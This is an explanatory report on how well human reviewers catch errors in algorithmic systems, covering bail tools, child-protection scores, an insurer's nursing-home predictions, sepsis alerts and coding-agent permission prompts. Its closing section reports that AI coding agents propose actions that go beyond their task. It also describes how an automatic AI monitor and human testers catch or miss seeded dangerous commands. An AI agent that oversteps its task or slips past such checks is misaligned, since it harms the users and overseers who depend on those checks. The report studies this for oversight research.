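When the proposed grade was too generous, the gaps were about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the effect of the AI label could have been as large as it was for harsh grades. But an analysis of both cases together found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

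Accepting the 5 unchanged would have left a gap of three points, so the average gap for a harsh grade was still about half of the original error, even though anyone could work out the right grade by counting. The difference between the AI and the colleague is small compared with this general reluctance to change an existing grade.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their task measures reluctance to override rather than the ability to spot a hidden mistake, although the paper's title suggests that the teachers missed the errors. No employer was watching, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. People can therefore leave a visible error uncorrected even when they have almost nothing to lose by overriding it.

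It is less clear why the teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. The paper attributes most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the AI was, but it also reports that they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been explaining their decision to themselves.

The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but not in the corresponding comparison groups. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, but they give no reason to assume that people who know more about technology will make better reviewers.

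### Large errors and small ones

Reviewers tended to catch small errors but let large ones pass in an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich, which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose almost identical estimates from the two sources and told the students that both were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

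When the students had to submit the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model to the human source. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points and they reported more confidence in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

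A likely reason is that the students had no information that would have revealed a large error. The model's worst predictions were presumably for people with misleading profiles, such as a strong student with an unpromising background, and the students saw only the profiles. A caseworker who knows about a custody dispute is much better able to recognise an error.

The result also complicates the case for letting people override an algorithm so that they will accept it. If staff would otherwise rely on something much worse, getting them to use the algorithm could be worth some lost accuracy. At ETH the added use gained nothing, because the human estimates that the students would otherwise have used were just as good.

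### Whether accountability makes people check

If reviewers miss errors because checking is tiring, making them accountable for the outcome might persuade them to check. *Automation bias*, a 1990s study by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka, Mark Burdick and Susan Heers, tested this with professional pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. According to an analysis done afterwards, performance depended instead on whether a pilot personally felt accountable.

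Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, describe studies of two groups of people in which those who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias.

People who felt more accountable tended to make fewer errors, but an instruction from the experimenter did not reliably make them feel that way. Conscientiousness, rather than accountability, may explain the fewer errors, since a conscientious pilot is likely both to check the instruments and to say that she feels responsible. Pilots may also be hard to influence with such instructions because they already know from their job that their decisions matter.

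What a reviewer is accountable for should also affect how many errors she catches. If she expects trouble only for overriding the system, she has less reason to look for errors. An employer who then measured her catch rate would conclude that she was inattentive, when the penalty for overriding had taught her not to pay attention. This makes it harder in a workplace than in a laboratory to tell whether a reviewer failed to override out of fear or because she didn't notice the error.

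### Rare errors and short sessions

None of these experiments came close to the low error rate of a mature system. Skitka's monitor failed on 12% of events, Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs were wrong 15% and 25% of the time, and the heart-sound AI was wrong in at least one case out of ten. If a system has an error rate of 0.1%, a participant who reviews 40 outputs has about a one in 25 chance of seeing even one error. To see how reviewers respond to 100 errors, a researcher would need 100,000 outputs, or 2,500 participants reviewing 40 each.

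Researchers make errors common in these experiments, which probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work. Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing visual searches missed far more targets when targets were rare. The catch rates in this section may therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of a system that almost never fails. Short sessions also leave little time for participants to get bored or lose their skills.

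On the other hand, people who see only a few dozen cases have little chance to learn a system's weaknesses. A radiologist who has used the same software for three years may know that it makes more errors on a particular kind of scan, and check those scans more carefully. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practiced with their AI on eight applications before the main task.

Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A doctor whose patient might die has more reason than a study volunteer to replay the recording, so real catch rates may be higher. But she also faces the consequences of a wrong override, which may make her more hesitant to trust what she hears.

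The evidence is strongest that people notice fewer problems when a machine is also monitoring for them, since the difference between 41% and 3% in the flight simulator is very large. The evidence that they notice even fewer as the machine improves is much weaker. Only Dell'Acqua's experiment gave different people systems of different reliability, and its best imperfect AI was right 85% of the time, whereas the claim is mainly about systems that are right at least 99% of the time. His perfect AI had a reputation similar to that of such a system, but it made no errors for recruiters to catch, so they could only add their own.

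## Data from courts, child protection and other deployed systems

Unlike experimenters, courts and welfare offices have no list of which outputs were wrong. Their records can show how often reviewers override a system when real people bear the consequences. Whether the overrides were right is much harder to establish, because an override often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it.

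In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug possession, traffic and gun charges. As McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025), the judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether the judge made a mistake, because nobody can know whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if she had released him.

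Researchers, too, can see what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done. They cannot use one group to predict the other, because judges try to detain the people they consider most dangerous. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to estimate what share of the bail judges in one American city made worse decisions than the city's risk tool. The answer could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all the detained defendants would have caused trouble or that none would.

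### Bail judges who overrode a risk tool

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, which they do not name. The city has given its judges risk scores and recommendations since the mid-2000s. By law, the judges must release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

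The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of those recommendations, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations. After a decade with such tools, judges were still willing to disagree with them, even when that meant releasing someone classed as high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers come to fear overriding an established system, although this system was far from perfect. The researchers estimate that about 14% of the people it recommended for release would miss court or be arrested again.

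Some of the overrides towards caution may also have been accidental. The study counts a defendant as detained if he cannot pay his bail, and a judge may have set an amount she thought he could pay.

The researchers used the court's system for assigning cases to find out whether the judges were right. A defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so over many cases the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases show how these people behave when free. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges had detained.

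They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk score. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Because the release rates match, a judge does not look worse than the tool merely for being stricter or more lenient.

On average, the people judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the people the tool would have released. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

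Many judges did badly even though most of the people they released against the tool's advice caused no trouble. The paper's figures imply a misconduct rate of about 29% for these defendants, compared with about 14% for people released in line with the tool's advice. A judge who had released fewer people against the tool's advice and more in line with it would have freed as many people with less misconduct. She would have had trouble learning this from her own cases, because most of her releases against the tool's advice seemed to work.

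Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing everybody would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges actually released. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because judges released only 83% of defendants.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, which the judges may have cared about more than other misconduct. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. A concern for racial fairness does not seem to explain the less accurate judges' mistakes, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions.

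These judges had little chance to learn anything the tool had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything during it. The finding is strong evidence against overrides made under such conditions, but weaker evidence against overrides by a judge who has time to study the case.

The researchers also compared the judges with a more sophisticated model that used the same information. This model reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Overriding a more accurate system would be expected to do more harm, and the results point in that direction, but the difference is within the margin of error and the judges never saw the better model's recommendations.

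### What the better judges do differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. This was probably more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well.

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those likely to do worse than the tool and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal histories, so a court administrator could not have distinguished the groups by override rates alone.

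Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish the groups either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could easily be chance, because the result was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested several other characteristics.

The judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the tool left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They paid too little attention to warnings from court staff, for instance that a defendant had threatened a witness, even though these warnings did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges made more use of supervision and of conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

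The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Another judge had usually made the release decision that went wrong, so they learned nothing from it about their own defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has suggested that the result could reflect fear of what happens to a judge who releases the wrong person, rather than poor reasoning.

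### Judges before an election

Elections provide a more direct test of whether outside pressure changes how often judges override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little.

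The tool was no more accurate in the weeks before the vote than in the weeks after, so its accuracy cannot explain why judges followed it more before the vote. The obvious explanation is that releasing someone against a recommendation to detain is riskier for a judge when voters are paying attention. This is good field evidence for part of the claim, that reviewers override less when an override could hurt them.

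The evidence does not show that the public became less safe. The overrides that the judges gave up were releases, so their caution harmed the defendants who stayed in jail. Fear would let a dangerous error through only if it stopped a judge from detaining someone the tool recommended releasing, and an election gives judges no obvious reason to avoid detaining people.

### A recommendation that carried no new information

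A judge may follow a recommendation because it tells her something about the defendant or because it protects her if the decision turns out badly. Tools usually supply the score and the recommendation together, so these reasons are hard to separate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in Kentucky where the recommendation came after the score.

Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points using a 12-question checklist. Officials told the judge the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the score. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (13 points or fewer). It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a brief one such as "flight risk" was enough.

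This recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants. Judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation must have influenced them in some way other than by conveying the risk.

Albright's 2024 draft examines borderline cases in detail. After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. Part of that gap came from other differences between the groups, which had different risk labels, and more of those with 14 points had a previous felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, a large effect given that only 16% of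 defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

One problem is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To check this, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the remaining cases reduces the effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2.

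The 2025 version therefore puts the increase for borderline cases at 30–40%, down from 50% in the earlier draft. The estimate for the period before the law rests on only three months of data. However, people facing minor charges with no risk factors also saw an increase of about 15 percentage points, and judges did not need a label to know that these defendants were low-risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation meant less personal blame for the judge when she made a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can say that she did what the legislature advised, rather than taking all the blame herself. This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's idea of the recommendation as a reference point. The 2024 draft gives an example of the opposite case, a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill six people.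 Critics said, among other things, that the low bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data are consistent with judges following recommendations for fear of blame, but do not prove it. Judges may have released more people simply because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override, even a short one. Albright's results rule out the theory that recommendations work only by informing judges, but do not distinguish between these other motives.

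Judges also continued to override the recommendation often. After an increase of 15 points from 31%, they still required money bail or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

Immigration officers may have responded to recommendations in a similar way. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Albright, ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its risk assessment tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed solely to the removal of those recommendations.

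None of this shows whether the Kentucky judges' overrides were right, but another policy in the state gives some indication. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) examined a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. This made it possible to see what people did after release when judges would otherwise have detained them. The programme cut hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and new arrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. For this group, at least, the detentions judges had been ordering seem to have prevented very little crime.

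### A fault that changed the scores

The best field evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the missing-outcome problem because they could tell that some scores were wrong without knowing what later happened to the child.

The county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The software looked up a family's records in several government databases and displayed a score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of those lookups wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores the staff had seen.

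Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault created an experiment that no ethics committee would have approved, because it gave false scores to people who were deciding whether to protect a child. It also tested the staff on errors they were not expecting.

The researchers analysed 11,802 calls about families from before and after the tool arrived, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, the staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If the staff had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct.

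They did just as well with the families at greatest risk. The tool labels a case a "mandatory" investigation if any child scores at least 18 for the risk of removal from home. Families who should have received this label were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was much too low as when the label appeared correctly.

The staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So they overrode some of the false alarms, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Except at the highest scores, they investigated families whose risk the tool had overstated about as often as families with correct scores.

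The catch rate for false mandatory labels was 43%. The false override rate must have been below 34%, the override rate for all mandatory labels. Even if half of the labels had been false, the false override rate would have been 25%, making the catch rate only 1.7 times as high. At those rates, overriding mandatory labels would reduce errors only if more than about 37% of the labels were wrong.

That calculation is probably unfair to the staff, because it treats the corrected score as the truth. A caseworker may have good reasons to close a case that the tool has correctly scored as high-risk, for example if another team has just visited the family. The county also cannot investigate every call, and it investigated about 45% of them both before and after it introduced the tool.

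The investigation results suggest that staff were responding to real danger. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison excludes families the staff screened out, because they were not investigated.

The fault affected the information that went into the score, but staff could still look up a family's original records in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is partly why the staff did well. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later, who have always had a score, may not do as well.

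The staff seem to have corrected individual cases without working out that the software was broken. The researchers suggest the staff might have found the fault if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score. But staff might then have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the records, which would have made them worse at catching errors.

The study covers the tool's first 17 months, before it had much of a track record. It shows that people can catch errors in a deployed system when they have independent information and the habit of using it, but it doesn't show whether the same staff would check as carefully after ten years of accurate scores. The staff might have rejected more false alarms without the approval rule.

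### Hiring managers and doctors

Employers who use tests to choose staff have the same missing-outcome problem with the applicants they reject. Hoffman, Kahn and Li dealt with this in 2018 by comparing managers instead of individual decisions. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study, managers who more often overrode the test recommendations hired worse staff overall. They should have hired better staff if their overrides had mostly reflected good private information about the applicants.

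The result comes from a commercial setting, where managers presumably wanted good staff and had no reason to worry about voters. But an average across managers cannot show that every override was a mistake. A manager could spot a few excellent candidates the test missed and still lower the overall quality of her hires by choosing too many others just because she liked them.

The evidence from medicine is also mixed, though it concerns written guidelines rather than software. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients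 to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have a strong incentive to get their own treatment right, so perhaps they know when a guideline does not apply.

### What a low override rate can mean

Reviewers often overrode the tool in all of the government systems described so far, but critics of human oversight tend to cite cases where reviewers rarely did. They say that clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1% of the profiles that a computer assigned to unemployed people, and that Spanish police kept about 95% of the risk levels produced by VioGén, a system that estimates whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner is likely to be attacked again. Both rates are unconfirmed.

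A careful reviewer of an excellent system can have almost the same override rate as one who never opens a file. But the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If VioGén's risk level were wrong in 20% of cases, officers who changed it in 5% of cases could be correcting at most a quarter of the errors. If it were wrong in 2% of cases, they could be correcting all of them. If the Polish profiles were wrong 10% of the time, clerks who changed fewer than 1% would be missing more than nine errors in ten. A very low override rate is therefore worrying when independent evidence shows that the system is often wrong. Without such evidence, it is weak evidence about the quality of review.

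Even when the override rate is clearly too low, it does not show why. The clerk may be afraid of her supervisor, have too many people waiting, or have stopped reading the files. She may also sincerely believe that the computer is more accurate than she is. Some of her disagreement may never appear in the figures, because if she can edit the answers that go into the system, she can get the profile she wants without recording an override.

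To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to see what changes the rate. In the election study, the tool stayed the same while the pressure on judges rose and fell, so researchers could detect the effect of scrutiny. In Allegheny, the fault changed the scores' accuracy but not the rules, so researchers could check whether staff were paying attention. To test the effect of workload in a similar way, a researcher could check whether clerks override more on quiet days. If they do, hiring more clerks might help, but promising not to punish them probably would not.

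Outcomes would also help, but protective measures tend to obscure whether a risk score was right. If a police officer accepts a high score and arranges protection for a woman, and her former partner stays away, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

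## How employers count, limit and punish overrides

Court filings, internal documents and interviews can help explain why staff rarely override a system, because they describe what an employer measured and what happened to people who disagreed with the system. Most of this evidence comes from journalists, plaintiffs, unions and companies promoting a product, so it matters who makes each claim and how the other side replies.

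### A target for matching the prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to public insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

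Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted that she could leave after 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer gave notice that it would stop paying, a naviHealth medical director cited that prediction in asserting that she had recovered enough. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

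A doctor in the loop could, in principle, have disagreed. But STAT (2023) reported in July that naviHealth employees had complained internally in 2021 that superiors rejected their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

For 2023, naviHealth set a target to keep stays within 1% of the days its algorithm projected, according to internal documents that STAT obtained. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, notes that STAT's story also quotes a named former employee who says the company fired her.

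naviHealth's reply is that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan.

A 1% margin leaves staff very little room to disagree with the predictions. Suppose an employee looks after 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Even if the target applies only to their combined total of 332 days, she can add just over three days. If one patient needs another week, she misses the target unless others leave earlier than predicted.

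Such a target makes an override costly whether or not it is right. If every override costs the reviewer a fixed amount k, on top of the penalties a for a wrong override and b for a wrong acceptance, her threshold for overriding rises from a/(a+b) to

(a + k) / (a + b).

Once k is as large as b, she never overrides, even when she is certain. At naviHealth, b may have been small, because a wrong denial causes trouble for the company mainly if the patient appeals. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

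### What the case says about track records

The naviHealth case is better evidence that employers penalize overrides than that the systems being overridden have strong track records. Ross and Herman found no published study of how well nH Predict performed in practice, so a publicly established record of accuracy cannot explain the pressure on staff. A more obvious motive is that the insurer pays for every extra day in a nursing home.

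In courts and radiology, reviewers often risk little by overriding towards caution. At naviHealth, staff could get into trouble for choosing a longer stay, which was safer for the patient. Whether staff are penalised for caution therefore seems to depend heavily on who pays for the cautious choice.

The 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If 0.2% appealed and 90% of them won, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on how many unappealed denials were wrong. The figure also describes the insurer's denials, not the software's predictions.

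Managers can quickly change how hard it is for staff to override a system. UnitedHealth had separate internal rules restricting who could receive rehabilitation. In December 2023, STAT reported, citing a current employee and internal documents, that managers had abruptly told clinical reviewers in early November to stop following those rules and use more discretion. The change came as lawmakers and Medicare officials were paying closer attention to insurers' denials.

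### The lawsuit over who decided

The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and want to represent other policyholders in a class action.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law takes precedence over them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The case therefore depends on whether those people really made the decisions.

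The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) could produce better evidence on this than journalists have obtained. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The company had objected that the request was too broad. The court agreed that the plaintiffs could not have every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records, but found the coordinators' records directly relevant.

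UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records could show whether evaluations and discipline changed then. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. In a July letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that newer government data showed the disparities it had found persisting or growing. The rise in denials is consistent with pressure on staff, but it could also have come from stricter criteria that staff applied willingly.

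InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got an extra month to produce the documents after it cited the volume of records. In August the company tried to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that it missed the deadline for doing so by more than a year.

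The court had not yet decided whether to allow a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question, and its *Scheduling Order* (2025) had let work with trial experts continue until April 2027. The allegations about nH Predict therefore remain unproven. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

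A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. A doctor working at that speed could not read the files, so she would have no reason to disagree with the system, even if she did not fear being punished for it. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked a court in October to approve a class of 3 million people.

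### Nurses and sepsis alerts

A nurse may disagree with a hospital's software without having the authority to override it. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, recalls an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that a routine dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

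A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in. Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. An earlier report, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says she received a slow infusion of fluids. Both reports credit the doctor's intervention, and neither mentions any punishment for Hart. The hospital would not comment on the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

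Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, faced a more formal restriction. *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because it did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an override. Allegheny caseworkers similarly needed a supervisor's approval, but a nurse may have only minutes to find the doctor.

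The Journal also asked whether hospitals should discipline nurses for wrong decisions about such alerts. A nurse could reasonably worry about discipline, but these accounts contain no example of a hospital punishing a nurse for an override.

The rule may also be sensible. If missing a case of sepsis does 20 times as much harm as treating a patient unnecessarily, a nurse should dismiss an alert only when she is more than 95% sure that it is false. If she is 90% sure, she should follow it, even though the treatment will usually turn out to be unnecessary. Hart had a stronger case, because he thought the usual treatment was dangerous for this woman whether or not she had sepsis.

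Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, mainly objects to the time alerts take. He estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but staff have to assess each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors the tools. According to KQED, the company says its program for detecting deteriorating patients saves about 500 lives a year. That could be true even if the program also produces inaccurate alarms and misses some patients, as a nurse there says.

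The largest American nurses' union surveyed 2,300 nurses, according to American Nurse. Among those in workplaces where AI heavily directs care, 69% said the AI routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most reportedly could not override it. The union campaigns on this issue, and its respondents may not be typical of nurses.

None of these nurses describes a system they consider nearly always right. Evaluations of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic found it substantially less accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic says the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better. Hospitals can evidently pressure staff to accept a system's output by building it into a protocol, long before the system has a strong track record.

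Employers can also withdraw a system that staff find unhelpful. UC Davis tried a wearable sensor called BioButton for about a year, and Beebe says nurses identified deteriorating patients much faster than the device did. The hospital decided not to adopt it, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers increasingly review the work of AI agents, which write code and can also run commands, install components and change files. A developer therefore has to check both the agent's actions while it works and the code it produces. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code, so a careful review of the code can miss them.

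The AI company Anthropic has published figures on its own coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, they were approving 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Approving 97% of actions could be correct if nearly all of them were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they were willing to disagree with it. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another way of doing the job, so the difference between rejecting 3% of actions and 39% of plans does not show how many dangerous commands people approved.

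Anthropic used a seeded error, a known wrong output placed among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI model that can block an agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

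The testers blocked only six of the commands that the automatic check allowed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so in this test the errors that the check missed were also harder for people to see.

These figures probably understate how careful a developer would be with her own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic check, and the article gives no false override rate for the testers.

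Participants caught far more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those who had ordinary permission prompts refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task, approving 96 of 238. Each person saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. That rarity may explain part of the gap, but the actions also differed.

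### Fatigue, trust or a different kind of oversight

Anthropic attributes the high approval rate largely to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts. In its experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is fairly direct evidence of fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who clicked through without reading may have reached more prompts, which could lower the later refusal rate even without fatigue.

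*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing a prompt immediately slows the work, even if no manager would object to the refusal.

New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. This rises to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual increase as a sign of growing trust, but notes that some users may only be changing a default setting that never suited them.

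Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it for only about ten sessions. Many of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. If they had stopped caring what it did, they would presumably have interrupted less.

That change may suit a developer who can recognize trouble. But she may also interrupt because she has changed her mind about the task or wants to add a detail. Someone who has turned off the prompts must also interrupt the agent to stop an action that she could previously have refused. And people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. None of these figures measures the share of harmful actions that experienced users catch.

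All three explanations can be true of the same person. She may click through routine prompts because she is tired of them, turn them off because the agent has been reliable, and then pay attention only when the work becomes risky. The figures do show that acceptance can reach 97% without any employer punishing overrides.

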